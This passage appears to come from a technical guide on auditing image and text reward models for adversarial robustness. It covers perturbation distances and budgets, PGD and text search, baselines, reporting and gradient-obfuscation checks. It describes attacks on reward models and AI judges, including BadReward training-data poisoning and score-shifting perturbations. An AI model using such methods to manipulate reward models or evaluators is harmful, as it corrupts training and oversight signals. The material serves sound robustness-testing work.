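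Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, favours l_∞ for a similar reason. Under l_0, l_1 and l_2, a digit can be closer to an example of another digit than to a noisy copy of itself. In his comparison, a 7 and a 9 are 3.21 apart in l_2, while changing all 784 pixels by 0.2 gives a distance of 5.6 and leaves the digit readable. In l_∞, the 7 and the 9 are 0.996 apart, almost the maximum, while the noisy copy is 0.2 from the original. Goodfellow adds that l_0 and l_1 can do better in other examples.

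Replacing the norm with a better distance can reduce these errors but not eliminate them. Tramèr and colleagues proved that a distance that always puts images of the same class closer together than images of different classes is as hard to build as a perfect classifier. With such a distance, anyone could label every new image correctly by copying the label of its nearest labelled example. A distance that perfectly tracked human preference would presumably be about as hard to build as a perfect reward model. A tester therefore has to choose a distance whose errors matter least for the test.

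### What an l_p test can still establish

An l_p distance is exact and reproducible, so two teams with the same pair of images and the same pixel scale will get the same number without having to agree on a neural network or its version. It also simplifies the search for perturbations within a budget. After each step, PGD gets back within an l_∞ budget by clipping any value that has moved too far, and within an l_2 budget by shortening the whole perturbation. Goodfellow notes that norms are convenient to implement and to study mathematically, and the Lipschitz guarantees for reward models also depend on them.

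The objections matter less when a reward model fails the test, because the tester can look at the images that caused the failure. If the original and the changed version look alike but their scores differ enough to reverse a preference, the fault is real, even if the same budget also allows images that look different. An attack need not use all the freedom its budget allows, and Sharif and colleagues say that their results do not mean the adversarial examples in earlier papers were visibly altered.

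The objections matter more when a model passes. The test does not cover shifts, rotations or other changes outside the budget. Formal guarantees, and training that keeps a model's score constant throughout the budget, have a further problem because they cover every image within the budget, including any that people would score differently. If the budget is too wide, such training could make a reward model ignore small defects that people dislike, such as a sixth finger on a hand. A small l_∞ budget is therefore a reasonable minimum standard, and failing it is more informative than passing it.

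### SSIM, LPIPS and Wasserstein distance

Perceptual distances try to follow human judgement more closely. The structural similarity index, or SSIM, compares two images through small windows and averages the results. In each pair of windows, it looks at average brightness, contrast and whether the pixels vary in the same pattern. For windows a and b with means μ, variances σ² and covariance σ_ab, the formula is

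SSIM = (2μ_a μ_b + c₁)(2σ_ab + c₂) / ((μ_a² + μ_b² + c₁)(σ_a² + σ_b² + c₂))

The constants keep the fraction stable when the other terms are close to zero. For pixel values from 0 to 1, they are usually c₁ = 0.0001 and c₂ = 0.0009. Identical windows score 1, and the lowest possible score is −1.

SSIM can differ greatly between changes with the same l_∞ size. Brightening a mid-grey window by 8/255 gives an SSIM of 0.998. Raising half of its pixels by 8/255 and lowering the other half by the same amount, in a fine-grained pattern, gives about 0.48 if the window was completely flat. The same pattern gives about 0.99 in a strongly textured window, where pixel values have a standard deviation of 0.2. This roughly matches what people see, since noise is much more visible in a clear sky than in grass. A single l_∞ budget for a whole photograph allows the same maximum change per pixel in both areas.

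SSIM handles movement badly. For the shifted stripes, the brightness and contrast stay the same but the pattern reverses, so the SSIM is close to −1. Sharif and colleagues report an SSIM of only 0.36 for their slightly transformed horse. They also found two pictures of different animals with an SSIM of 0.89, higher than the 0.77 between the first picture and a noisy copy of it. Still, their user studies suggest that SSIM measures something that the norms don't. With the l_2 distance fixed at 6, people correctly labelled 89 percent of the images made with a high-SSIM starting point but only 57 percent of those made with a low-SSIM one.

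LPIPS, or learned perceptual image patch similarity, compares two images by their activations at several layers of a neural network trained to classify photographs, commonly AlexNet or VGG. At each position in a layer, the activations form a vector, which LPIPS scales to length one. It then subtracts one image's vector from the other's, weights the entries, and squares and sums them. It averages these sums over positions and adds up the layers. The weights come from people's judgements about which of two distorted patches looks closer to an original. Identical images have an LPIPS of 0, and larger values mean less similar images.

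Because LPIPS compares features instead of individual pixels, it is usually less sensitive to small movements than SSIM is. But its values depend on the network, the image size and the pixel scaling, so an LPIPS of 0.1 has no fixed visual meaning. The network is also vulnerable to adversarial examples, so a search that uses LPIPS as its budget may find a change that people can easily see but that has a small LPIPS. A faint perturbation can also change the network's features enough to produce a large LPIPS.

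Wasserstein distance measures the work needed to rearrange one image's brightness into the other's, calculated as the amount moved times the distance it moves. Dividing by the total brightness gives the average distance moved. For the shifted stripes, that is one pixel, which is suitably small for two pictures that look so alike. The measure fails on noise. Turning a flat mid-grey image into a black and white checkerboard of single pixels means moving half of the brightness one pixel to the side, for an average of 0.5. The checkerboard therefore counts as a smaller change than the shift of the stripes, although anyone who looks closely can tell it from plain grey. The basic version also requires both images to have the same total brightness, so it can't measure a simple brightening unless the tester first rescales the images or adds a penalty for the extra brightness. Searching is slower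 too, because bringing an image back within a Wasserstein budget means solving a transport problem, whereas an l_∞ budget only requires clipping values.

A tester can combine measures. Requiring both a small l_∞ distance and a small LPIPS, for example, rules out some visible changes that the norm alone would allow. Sharif and colleagues warn, however, that this still excludes harmless shifts that exceed one of the limits. Accepting images that satisfy either limit can admit visible changes, because a change then has to meet only one of them. It is usually clearer to test shifts and crops separately, with a budget in pixels or degrees.

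### How visible is a budget of 8/255?

Some recent papers keep an l_∞ budget during the search and calculate perceptual distances afterwards. Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer*, did this for models that answer questions about images. Their attack changes the model's apparent confidence but not its answer. They compared it with two ordinary changes, saving the image as a high-quality JPEG and cropping it by two pixels before resizing. Duan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Illusion*, used the same budget in BadReward, an attack that plants altered images in a reward model's training data. They report results for images from two generators.

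| Change | LPIPS | SSIM |
|---|---|---|
| High-quality JPEG | 0.006 | 0.967 |
| Confidence attack, 8/255 | 0.067 | 0.892 |
| Two-pixel crop and resize | 0.074 | 0.696 |
| BadReward, Z-Image-Turbo images, 8/255 | 0.223 | 0.896 |
| BadReward, Flux.1 images, 8/255 | 0.232 | 0.903 |

The confidence attack is about eleven times as large as the JPEG change and slightly smaller than the crop when measured by LPIPS, but much milder than the crop when measured by SSIM. Khanmohammadi and colleagues describe their perturbation as small but not strictly imperceptible, and say that a minority of the changes are visible on close inspection. Scores varied widely between images, even though every image met the same l_∞ limit. The largest LPIPS was 0.385, almost six times the mean, and the lowest SSIM was 0.666.

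The two attacks have almost the same SSIM, but BadReward's LPIPS is more than three times as high. A larger pixel change is unlikely to explain the difference. Duan and colleagues report a peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) of 35.4 to 36.0 decibels. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, PSNR is −20 log₁₀(RMS change), so the RMS change was only about 4/255, half the maximum under the budget. Khanmohammadi and colleagues do not report a PSNR, and their average l_∞ distance, which was close to the limit, measures only the largest change in each image. Their RMS change could in principle have been smaller than BadReward's.

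Different versions of LPIPS could account for some or all of the gap. Khanmohammadi and colleagues used the AlexNet version, with pixels scaled from −1 to 1. The main text of *The Alignment Illusion* doesn't specify the LPIPS network or the image size. Image size could matter because resizing weakens fine noise. If the width and height are halved before measuring, each new pixel averages four old ones, and independent changes of ±8/255 shrink to an RMS of 4/255. Resizing before both measurements should also have raised SSIM, but the two studies' SSIM values are nearly equal. This is only weak evidence against resizing as the explanation, because SSIM also depends on texture and the studies used different images.

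The attacks' aims could also matter. BadReward changes an image so that its features in a frozen image encoder resemble those of a different image. Perturbations often carry over between networks, so this could also raise LPIPS, which measures feature changes in another network. The confidence attack has to keep the model's answer the same, which may limit how far it can shift the features. None of these explanations has direct support yet. Calculating LPIPS for both sets of images at the same size, with both AlexNet and VGG, would show how much of the gap comes from the measurement.

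Duan and colleagues also ran a small blind study, with 120 image pairs and three annotators per pair. The annotators flagged 0.83 percent of the altered images, or one in 120, as anomalous, and preferred the altered image to a deliberately worse one in 91.67 percent of pairs. With a sample that small, the true rate of flagging could be close to 5 percent. The results support the claim that the altered images look acceptable, but they don't show that people couldn't tell an altered image from its original. Images with a high LPIPS can still rarely be flagged, since people who see one image at a time have nothing to compare it with.

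### How to set the budget

A tester can work through the following steps before measuring how far the reward model's score moves.

1. Write down which changes the reward model should withstand. An l_∞ budget suits faint tampering across the whole image, and an l_0 budget suits a few altered pixels. Shifts, crops and rotations need a separate test. State the pixel scale, and state whether the budget applies to the original file or to the resized image that the model receives.

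2. Try several budgets, such as 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 divided by 255, on images like those the model will score in use. Include images with large flat areas, where noise is easiest to see. Save each changed image as an ordinary 8-bit file and measure that file, because rounding can remove part of the perturbation. In the experiments by Khanmohammadi and colleagues, 6.1 percent of the saved attack images were identical to the originals, mostly because the changes had rounded away.

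3. Measure ordinary changes on the same images, including a high-quality JPEG and a slight crop. Calculate their perceptual distances and their reward scores. If saving a JPEG already reverses many preferences, the model has a problem that doesn't depend on an attacker.

4. Ask people to compare each changed image with its original. To test visibility, show three images, two of them identical, and ask which one is different. Guessing gives one third correct. To test quality, show the original and the changed version in random order and ask which is better. If the change makes no difference, each should win about half the time. The quality comparison matters more for a reward model, because a visible change that people don't mind should not affect the score much.

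5. Choose the largest budget at which the human results stay within a tolerance set in advance. The sample has to be large enough for that tolerance. With 120 independent comparisons, a true rate of 50 percent can easily come out anywhere between 41 and 59 percent. Narrowing that range to three points either side takes about 1,070 comparisons. Several answers about the same image count for less than answers about different images.

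6. Run the attack within the chosen budget and repeat the human comparison on a sample of the images it finds, especially those that reverse a preference. Random noise is a poor stand-in here, because an attack may put its changes where people notice them more. If people also change their preference for an image, remove it from the count of reward model errors.

7. Report the distances of the final images as well as the budget. Useful figures are the l_∞ distance, the RMS change, SSIM and LPIPS, with the mean and the worst case for each. Name the LPIPS network and the image size, and say whether images that the attack failed to change count towards the averages. Place these figures next to the change in score and the share of reversed preferences, so that a reader can judge whether the score moved further than the picture did.

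## Choosing a distance and a budget for text

A tester can change every pixel of an image slightly and then check whether people notice. Words can't be changed by small amounts in this way, so a tester has to decide what makes two texts close before setting a budget. The same pair of sentences can be close by one common measure and far apart by another.

### Why pixel norms do not carry over

A language model receives text as a list of token numbers, each marking a place in a fixed vocabulary. The numbers are only labels, so the difference between two of them doesn't measure how similar the tokens are. For example, tokens 5,000 and 5,001 may have nothing in common.

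One-hot vectors avoid this problem by representing each token as a list with a 1 in that token's place and 0 everywhere else. Replacing one token changes two entries by 1 each, which gives an l_1 distance of 2, an l_2 distance of 1.41 and an l_∞ distance of 1. These distances are the same whether "safe" becomes "harmless" or "lethal". No smaller change is possible, so a norm on one-hot vectors can at most count how many tokens differ. In *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification*, Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016) considered small perturbations inappropriate for such inputs and applied them to the word embeddings instead.

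*Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) points out that two different texts are never entirely indistinguishable. Lookalike characters are a near exception. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025), a set of tests for reward models, replaces Latin letters with near-identical ones from other alphabets, such as the Cyrillic "е". A reader sees no difference, but the model receives different tokens. Otherwise, a tester has to use visible changes that should not affect the score.

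### A ball around the embeddings

Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, add a separate perturbation δᵢ to the embedding of each token i and limit each one:

‖δᵢ‖ₚ ≤ ε for every token i

With an l_2 limit, PGD shortens any δᵢ that has grown longer than ε. The alternative is a single budget for the whole sequence:

√(‖δ₁‖₂² + ‖δ₂‖₂² + … + ‖δₙ‖₂²) ≤ ε

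A whole-sequence limit uses the Frobenius norm, the ordinary l_2 norm of all the entries together, so a search can use the whole budget on one token. If gᵢ is the gradient of the score at token i, the largest score change is, to first order, ε(‖g₁‖₂ + … + ‖gₙ‖₂) with per-token limits and ε√(‖g₁‖₂² + … + ‖gₙ‖₂²) with a whole-sequence limit. For a response of 400 tokens with equally large gradients, the same ε allows 20 times as much change with per-token limits. Per-token limits also give longer responses a larger total budget, so a tester should compare responses of similar length.

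Li and Qiu (2020), in *TAVAT*, object that a whole-sequence limit ignores that tokens play different roles. Their method allows larger changes to tokens with larger gradients, while keeping the total change within a Frobenius budget. They designed it to make language models more accurate. In a test of a reward model, it would concentrate the change on the tokens that affect the score most, which may be the ones that state the answer.

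At realistic budgets, the ball usually contains no text except the original. Xhonneux and colleagues set ε between 0.05 and 0.1 relative to the average size of a token embedding. Two embeddings of length 1 are √(2 − 2c) apart, where c is the cosine of the angle between them, so a distance of at most 0.1 requires a cosine of at least 0.995. Few pairs of words are likely to be that close. The ball also excludes insertions and deletions at any ε, because each perturbation has exactly one δᵢ for each original token.

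An embedding test can therefore overstate what a writer could do, because it may find a large score change at a point that corresponds to no text. It can also understate the risk, because replacing a single word usually moves that word's embedding far outside the ball being tested.

The main advantage of perturbing embeddings is speed. To find one adversarial example, Xhonneux and colleagues used about 1/128 as much computation as the search over real tokens that they compared it with. Training against these artificial points also made models harder to attack with real text. In *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, Fu and Wang (2026) offer a theoretical explanation based on a simplified linear transformer.

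### Comparing embedding budgets across models

Suppose two copies of a reward model give every text the same score, but one stores its embeddings at a tenth of the size and multiplies them by ten after looking them up. If the tester adds δ to the stored embeddings, a budget of 0.01 has ten times the effect on that copy, even though both copies are equally sensitive to changes in the text.

Training budgets can differ widely between models. Tamber and colleagues chose the budget ε by the loss on held-out data, which gave 2⁻⁸ for a search model built on BERT, 2⁻⁹ for a reranker built on Qwen3 and 2⁻¹³ for a reward model built on Llama 3.2. The search model's budget is 32 times the reward model's, but the tasks, training data and underlying models also differ, so the ratio does not show that the reward model is 32 times as fragile.

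Dividing ε by the average length of the embeddings removes the difference in units. If this average is 0.6 in model A and 12 in model B, an ε of 0.03 is 5 percent of the average in A but 0.25 percent in B. A fair test at 5 percent uses 0.03 for A and 0.6 for B. The average should cover the tokens in the test texts, since rare tokens may have unusual lengths. The report of a test should also state whether δ is added before or after any multiplication of the embeddings.

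Average length can still mislead if all the embeddings share a large common part. Any two embeddings of length 1 are about 1.41 apart if they point in unrelated directions, but only 0.45 apart if the common part gives every pair a cosine of 0.9. A budget of 0.1 then covers more than a fifth of the distance to another token instead of a fourteenth. Dividing ε by the median distance from a token to its nearest neighbour corrects for this. A result of 0.5 means that the perturbation can move a typical token halfway to its nearest neighbour.

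A single number cannot fully describe the budget, because embeddings can vary widely in some directions and hardly at all in others. In the model that Fu and Wang analyse, a matrix turns the input into embeddings, and its singular values measure how much it stretches each direction. An embedding change of length ε can then correspond to an input change as small as ε divided by the largest singular value or, if the matrix loses no information, as large as ε divided by the smallest. Their inputs are ordinary numerical vectors, so this conversion does not apply directly to tokens, but a budget with the same radius in every direction still does not account for the same kind of unevenness in a real embedding table.

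### Counting edits

Edit distance, or Levenshtein distance, is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one text into another. The units can be characters, tokens or words. A program finds it by filling in a table in which D(i, j) is the distance between the first i units of one text and the first j of the other:

D(i, j) = min( D(i−1, j) + 1, D(i, j−1) + 1, D(i−1, j−1) + c )

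Here c is 0 if the two current units match and 1 if they don't, and the first row and column count up from 0.

Suppose a user asks whether a dose of medicine is safe, and the correct answer is "The dose is safe".

| Changed answer | Word edits | Character edits | Meaning | Correct effect on the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The dosage is safe | 1 | 2 | kept | little or none |
| The dose is unsafe | 1 | 2 | reversed | large fall |
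| The dose is not safe | 1 | 4 | reversed | large fall |
| That amount can be taken without danger | 7 | at least 23 | kept | little or none |

The answers with "dosage" and "unsafe" are equally far from the original by either count, but only "unsafe" makes the answer wrong. Adding "not" reverses the meaning with a one-word edit. The last answer keeps the original meaning even though it shares no words with the original.

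A good reward model should therefore lower its score sharply for "not" and hold it steady for the paraphrase. No bound based on edit distance can express both requirements. Suppose the score should fall by 4 points for "not", which is one word edit, and move by at most 0.2 for the paraphrase, which is seven. If the bound allows K points per word edit, K must be at least 4 to permit the fall, and the paraphrase may then move the score by up to 28 points. Limiting the paraphrase to 0.2 requires K to be below 0.03, and then "not" can hardly affect the score. Training a reward model to give stable scores to all texts within a few edits would make it ignore negation, just as training with an overly wide l_∞ budget can make an image classifier ignore a changed digit.

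A test of stability therefore also needs a test of sensitivity. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *The Trickle-Down Impact of Reward (In-)Consistency on RLHF*, built one from pairs of similar prompts with different correct responses. For example, one prompt asks for the primary colours in subtractive colour models and the other asks for those in additive models. Given one of the prompts, the reward model should score the correct response above the other prompt's response. Models built on LLaMa-7B did so 53.6 percent of the time, barely better than chance, while people did so 82.8 percent of the time. The human figure comes from three of the researchers, who voted on 100 examples, and the reward models are now old.

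Shen and colleagues also kept the response fixed and compared its scores under the two prompts, and the models' accuracy was 49.4 percent. This result is harder to interpret because training on preference pairs leaves the general level of scores for each prompt arbitrary. Even a model that perfectly ranks the responses to each prompt could fail this comparison.

Edit distance suits typing errors, stray spaces and lookalike characters, but the tester has to exclude edits that produce another word, since changing one letter turns "The dose is now safe" into "The dose is not safe". The number of texts to check also grows quickly with the number of edits. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a 200-token response has about 20 million variants with one token replaced and about 200 trillion with two.

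Tamber and colleagues let their searches run for up to 512 steps, rather than fixing a small budget, and report how many were needed. The number of steps can exceed the edit distance, because a later step can change the same word again. After many steps, the correct score may also have changed. In one example, the search starts with a passage about trees and a query about whether caffeine is a narcotic. After 113 word swaps, the passage ranks first, but its second half is now about coffee. It still doesn't answer the query, but there is some reason for a search model to rank it higher than before.

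### Similarity scores from a sentence encoder

A sentence encoder turns a whole text into one vector, u for the original and v for the changed version. The usual similarity score is the cosine of the angle between them:

similarity = (u · v) / (‖u‖₂ ‖v‖₂)

A budget on this measure is a minimum score, such as 0.9. It allows any amount of rewording as long as the two vectors point in nearly the same direction, and it usually rules out a change of subject. Encoders learn from data which texts belong together, so this measure can capture the relation between "dose" and "amount", which edit distance cannot.

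A single important word may have little effect on the vector of a long text. Suppose a crude encoder averages the vectors of the words, which are all equally long and at right angles to each other. Adding "not" to "The dose is safe" then gives a cosine similarity of √(4/5), or 0.89, with the original. Adding it to a 100-word answer gives √(100/101), or 0.995. Real encoders are much better, but a threshold that works for single sentences may still be too lenient for long responses. Comparing the texts sentence by sentence and using the lowest score reduces the problem.

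Thresholds also vary widely between studies. For *reWordBench*, Wu and colleagues delete a random word and accept the result if its similarity to the original is at least 0.7. They acknowledge that this does not guarantee the same meaning. The deleted word could be "not", for example. Shen and colleagues treat scores between 0.75 and 0.9 as a sign that two prompts are similar but not equivalent. The two studies used different encoders, so their numbers are not directly comparable, and neither threshold has a fixed meaning outside its own study.

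Morris and colleagues used human judgement to set similarity thresholds for two attacks that replace words with synonyms. People rated whether the changes preserved the meaning on a scale from 1 to 5, where 4 means "agree", and the two attacks averaged 3.28 and 2.70. Raising the ratings to about 4 required a minimum similarity of 0.9 between swapped words and 0.98 between sentences. With these thresholds and a grammar checker, the success rate of one attack fell from between 85 and 95 percent to between 5 and 15 percent, depending on the dataset. Removing only the threshold for swapped words brought it back to at least 53 percent. The attacks targeted text classifiers from 2020, so the rates don't carry over to current reward models. But they show that most of an attack's apparent success can come from a loose definition of "same meaning".

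Loose constraints can also distort comparisons between attacks. One of the two attacks had a higher reported success rate, but the order reversed when Morris and colleagues applied the same constraints to both. *Preserving Semantics in Textual Adversarial Attacks* (2022) calls success rate alone fundamentally flawed for this reason, and adds human ratings of the altered texts.

An encoder can also wrongly rate a changed text as close to the original. *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples* (2020) calls such texts second-order adversarial examples, regardless of how the model under test responds to them. A search that tries thousands of candidates is likely to find some of them, because it keeps whichever candidate passes the filter and moves the score most.

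### Rewrites with the same meaning

The remaining option is to drop numerical distance and ask whether the two texts mean the same thing. This allows any change in wording, order or length that keeps the meaning, but rules out an edit as small as adding "not" if it changes the meaning. The judgment can be a yes or no, or a rating that must reach a minimum, such as the average of 4 that Morris and colleagues propose.

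Language models can supply the rewrites. Tamber and colleagues instruct a model to paraphrase a response without adding, removing or changing information, and to keep its tone, style and any errors. Some other rewrites follow fixed rules that preserve the meaning. Wu and colleagues, for instance, put spaces around punctuation marks, and shorten Python programs by renaming variables and removing unnecessary spaces. These are the easiest to trust, but they cover only a small part of the changes a writer could make.

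Whether a rewrite keeps the meaning depends on the prompt. "That amount can be taken without danger" works as an answer about tablets but would be odd as an answer about the radiation dose from an X-ray. Judges therefore need to see the prompt along with both texts.

A change that preserves a response's meaning can still affect its quality. Wu and colleagues note that putting a response in quotation marks leaves its meaning intact but could justify a lower score for style. They therefore apply the same type of change to both responses in a pair and check whether the reward model's ranking stays the same. If only one response is changed, the tester can ask people whether they prefer the original or the changed version, and expect equal scores only when people have no preference.

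### Checking that the meaning survived

Morris and colleagues recommend asking people whether the changes preserve the meaning of the original text, not whether the two texts are similar. People may call texts similar when they differ by only a few words, even if those words change the meaning.

A language model can check whether a rewrite preserves meaning faster than people can, but the check is circular when the checker has the same weaknesses as the reward model, which is itself usually a modified language model. If both miss a misplaced negation, the checker approves the rewrite, the reward model's score stays the same and the test records a pass. If only the checker misses it, the reward model correctly lowers its score and the test records a failure. Using a checker that comes from a different model family and didn't write the rewrites makes shared errors less likely but can't rule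 them out.

Even a small error rate in the checker can account for most of the reported failures. Suppose the checker approves 1,000 rewrites, 30 of which change the meaning. The reward model reverses its preference in 24 of those 30 cases, as it should, and in 19 of the other 970. The test then reports 43 failures, but the reward model was right in 24 of them. A random sample of 100 rewrites would contain only about three of the checker's mistakes, which the tester might dismiss as unimportant. People should therefore review all the reversals, or a large sample of them, without seeing the scores, as well as a random sample of the rewrites that did not reverse the preference.

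The tester can also measure the checker's error rate directly by planting known cases among the rewrites. Some should change the meaning slightly, by adding a "not", changing a number or dropping a condition such as "for adults". Others should be paraphrases that people have approved. If the tester reports the share of planted changes that the checker misses alongside the reversal rate, readers can judge how many of the reversals could be the checker's mistakes.

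## Searching within the budget and checking the test

After choosing a distance and a budget, the tester searches for the permitted change that moves the reward score most. No practical method is guaranteed to find that change in a large network, so if the search finds only small score changes, the reward model may be stable or the search may have been poor. Much of the work in an audit goes into determining which is true.

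### Fixing the claim

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) argues that a claim of robustness has to state the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. Otherwise, either no experiment could contradict the claim or almost any experiment would. A testable claim about an image reward model might be that fewer than 5 percent of preferences reverse when an attacker who has the model's parameters changes the lower-scoring image of a pair by at most 4/255 in l_∞. The team should write down the claim and the test pairs before searching.

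A team auditing its own model has white-box access and should use it. Carlini and colleagues point out that robustness against an attacker with full knowledge implies robustness against one with less, but not the other way around.

A fair comparison between two models requires the same test pairs. Tamber and colleagues removed every prompt on which any of their models already preferred a rejected response, then drew 100 prompts from the rest and used them for every model. The removed prompts probably had small margins, so reversal rates could be higher on everyday data.

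### One gradient step, or many

The one-step method computes the gradient of the score once, at the original input, then moves the input by the full budget in the best first-order direction. Under l_∞, for example, it changes every value by ε in whichever direction raises the score.

PGD uses the same idea in small steps, so it can follow a score that curves:

1. Start from a random perturbation within the budget.
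2. Compute the gradient of the score at the changed input.
3. Take a short step in the best first-order direction.
4. If the perturbation is now too large, project it, which means replacing it with the nearest one that the budget allows.
5. Clip any pixel that has left its valid range, and keep the result if its score is the best so far.
6. Repeat from step 2 for a fixed number of steps, then begin again from another random start.

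For l_∞, the projection clips each entry of δ to the range from −ε to ε. For l_2, it multiplies any perturbation longer than ε by ε/‖δ‖₂. Suppose the l_2 budget is 0.5, the current perturbation is (0.3, −0.4, 0), which is at the limit, and the gradient there is (6, −3, 2), with length 7. A step of length 0.35 along the gradient adds (0.3, −0.15, 0.1) and gives (0.6, −0.55, 0.1), whose length is 0.82. Multiplying by 0.5/0.82 brings it back within the budget, to (0.37, −0.34, 0.06). If the gradient stayed constant, the score change would grow from 3.0 to 3.3, and the maximum within the budget would be 3.5. With an l_∞ budget of 0.5, clipping would instead give (0.5, −0.5, 0.1).

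The pixel clipping in step 5 can't make the change exceed the budget. The original pixel was within the valid range, so clipping can only move the changed pixel closer to its original value.

The extra steps can greatly lower measured accuracy. *Modeling Adversarial Noise for Adversarial Training*, a 2021 paper on image classifiers, reports 76.81 percent accuracy for its hardened model after one PGD step and 44.83 percent after 40. Stopping after one step would have missed more than half of the errors found after 40. Carlini and colleagues write that a search on colour photographs within a budget of 8/255, moving one pixel level at a time, generally converges within 100 or 1,000 steps. They also recommend at least ten random starts.

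PGD can also handle conditions that have no simple projection. In the confidence attack of Khanmohammadi and colleagues, the search could pass through images that changed the model's answer, but it returned only the best image that kept the answer the same. Someone testing a reward model could limit LPIPS in the same way.

### Searching over text

Because text is discrete, the search proposes edited versions of a response, scores them, keeps the best few and edits those again. Gradients can help shortlist edits, but the reward model still has to score each candidate, because a first-order estimate of the change in score is unreliable over the distance from one token to another. The tester discards any candidate that exceeds the edit limit or changes the response's meaning, instead of projecting it back into the allowed set.

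Search length matters even more for text than for images. Tamber and colleagues scored 256 candidates at each step, and they warn that smaller search budgets make models look more robust than they are. Even their usual limit of 512 steps can be too low. In one example, simple character and word edits made a rejected response win only after 4,295 steps, although so many edits may also have changed the correct score.

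### Baselines

The first baseline for a score change is the difference between two scores of the unchanged input. Some models give slightly different outputs on identical inputs because the order in which the hardware adds numbers can vary, and automated judges that sample their wording can vary much more. A score change smaller than this variation isn't evidence that the perturbation had an effect.

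The second is random noise of the same size. For an l_∞ budget, each value should move up or down at random by exactly ε. Noise drawn uniformly between −ε and ε has an RMS size of only 0.58ε, so it tests the reward model too weakly. The tester should try many draws and keep the best one for each input, since the search also keeps its best result.

The third is ordinary processing, such as JPEG compression and slight cropping for images, or approved paraphrases for text. Wang and colleagues included noise and blur in their tests of automated judges. The table gives the average score over 750 images, from 0 to 100, for two judges built on the vision-language models LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B. In the "yes/no" columns, the score is the probability that the judge answers "yes" when asked whether the image shows the prompt. In the last column, the score is a rating the judge writes.

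| Change | LLaVA, yes/no | Qwen, yes/no | Qwen, rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (score) | 63.0 | 75.4 | 82.0 |
| Gaussian noise | −0.5 | +0.2 | +0.6 |
| Gaussian blur | −0.9 | −8.0 | −7.2 |
| 100-step PGD, 8/255 | +35.6 | +13.6 | +11.2 |

Noise hardly moved the scores, so the rises under PGD come from the direction of the change. The fall under blur is harder to interpret, because a blurred picture is worse and may deserve a lower score. Larger rises than those found with PGD may be possible, because the search pushed the judge towards answering "yes" to questions about the picture, and towards the internal state it has for high-scoring images, instead of maximising any one of these scores directly.

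### What to report

An average rise of 0.5 could mean that every score rose by 0.5, or that one in ten rose by 5 and the rest did not change. A report should therefore give the median, 95th percentile and maximum change. It should also give the change divided by the median margin, so that readers can compare models, and the share of preferences reversed.

If the tester runs several searches, they should count a pair as reversed when any search reverses it. Carlini and colleagues recommend this instead of a separate average for each search. Suppose PGD reverses 30 pairs out of 100 and a second search reverses 12, including 4 that PGD missed. The reversal rate is then 34 percent.

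Results at several budgets are more useful than a single figure because they show whether failures begin at changes nobody could see, and they help to check the search. For images, the tester can run PGD at each budget, or use repeated halving to find the smallest budget that reverses each pair. For text, the number of steps plays a similar role. When Tamber and colleagues hardened their reward model, the success rate of one kind of word replacement fell only slightly, from 99.3 to 97.0 percent, but the average number of steps rose from 48.6 to 83.1. Their procedure records 512 steps for a search that fails, so the average can understate the difficulty when many searches fail. The median avoids this problem as long as more than half succeed.

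The realised distance of the saved inputs belongs in the report too, because it shows whether the search used its budget.

### Hidden or useless gradients

PGD fails when the gradient doesn't point towards a higher score. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine image-classifier defences from one conference and found that seven relied on this effect. They got past six of the seven completely and one partly, within the attack limits specified for each defence.

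"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" describes three causes of unusable gradients. Some operations, such as rounding, have no useful slope. Random operations give a different gradient each time. In very long computations, the gradient can become too small or too large to use. All three can occur in a scoring system that wasn't designed as a defence, for example when it rounds its ratings, crops images at random or samples a written verdict. The tester can often get around them by leaving the rounding out of the gradient calculation or by averaging the gradient over many random draws.

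Athalye and colleagues list five warning signs:

- The one-step method does better than PGD.
- A search without gradients does better than one with them.
- An unlimited budget doesn't give complete success.
- Random sampling finds failures that PGD missed.
- A larger budget doesn't produce more failures.

Running the search with an unlimited budget is an especially clear check for a preference pair. With no limit, the search could turn the lower-scoring image into an exact copy of the other one, so it should at least reach a tie. If it doesn't, the search is flawed. The same holds for text when the search may insert, delete and replace tokens, because turning one response into the other never takes more edits than the longer response has tokens.

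The classifier in *Modeling Adversarial Noise for Adversarial Training* passes all five checks. For instance, its accuracy falls from 44.83 percent at 8/255 to 26.59, 14.66 and 8.12 percent as the budget doubles three times, and 100,000 random samples per image found no failure that PGD had missed. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) proposes a sixth sign, a large gap between reasonable one-step attacks and stronger ones, because it suggests that the gradient at the original input is a poor guide. By that standard, the drop from 76.81 to 44.83 percent needs a closer look, though it may be harmless if the single step was much shorter than the budget.

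Passing the checks doesn't prove that a defence is robust either. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (2022) describes a defence that adds random noise inside the network. It passed all five checks, even though its apparent robustness came mainly from obscured gradients.

A tester can also try the search on a function with a known answer. For a linear score w·x and an l_∞ budget, the largest change is exactly ε‖w‖₁ as long as no pixel hits the end of its range. If PGD doesn't find that number, the code is wrong. Carlini and colleagues similarly suggest running a new attack on a deliberately weakened model.

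### Other faults and their signs

If doubling the number of steps produces more reversals, the original search used too few. Step size also matters, since five steps of 1/255 can't move a pixel more than 5/255 from where it started. Plotting the best score against the number of steps shows whether the score has stopped improving.

**Changes lost in processing.** A search may work on exact decimals while the deployed system reads 8-bit files and resizes them. Khanmohammadi and colleagues lost changes to rounding, and saving images as JPEGs at quality 50 removed between a quarter and two thirds of the range over which their attack could move the confidence score. A gap between the score during the search and the score of the saved file is a sign of this fault. The tester should use the saved file's score and include the real system's processing in the search. Otherwise, a low figure shows only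 that the processing weakened changes found by a search that ignored it.

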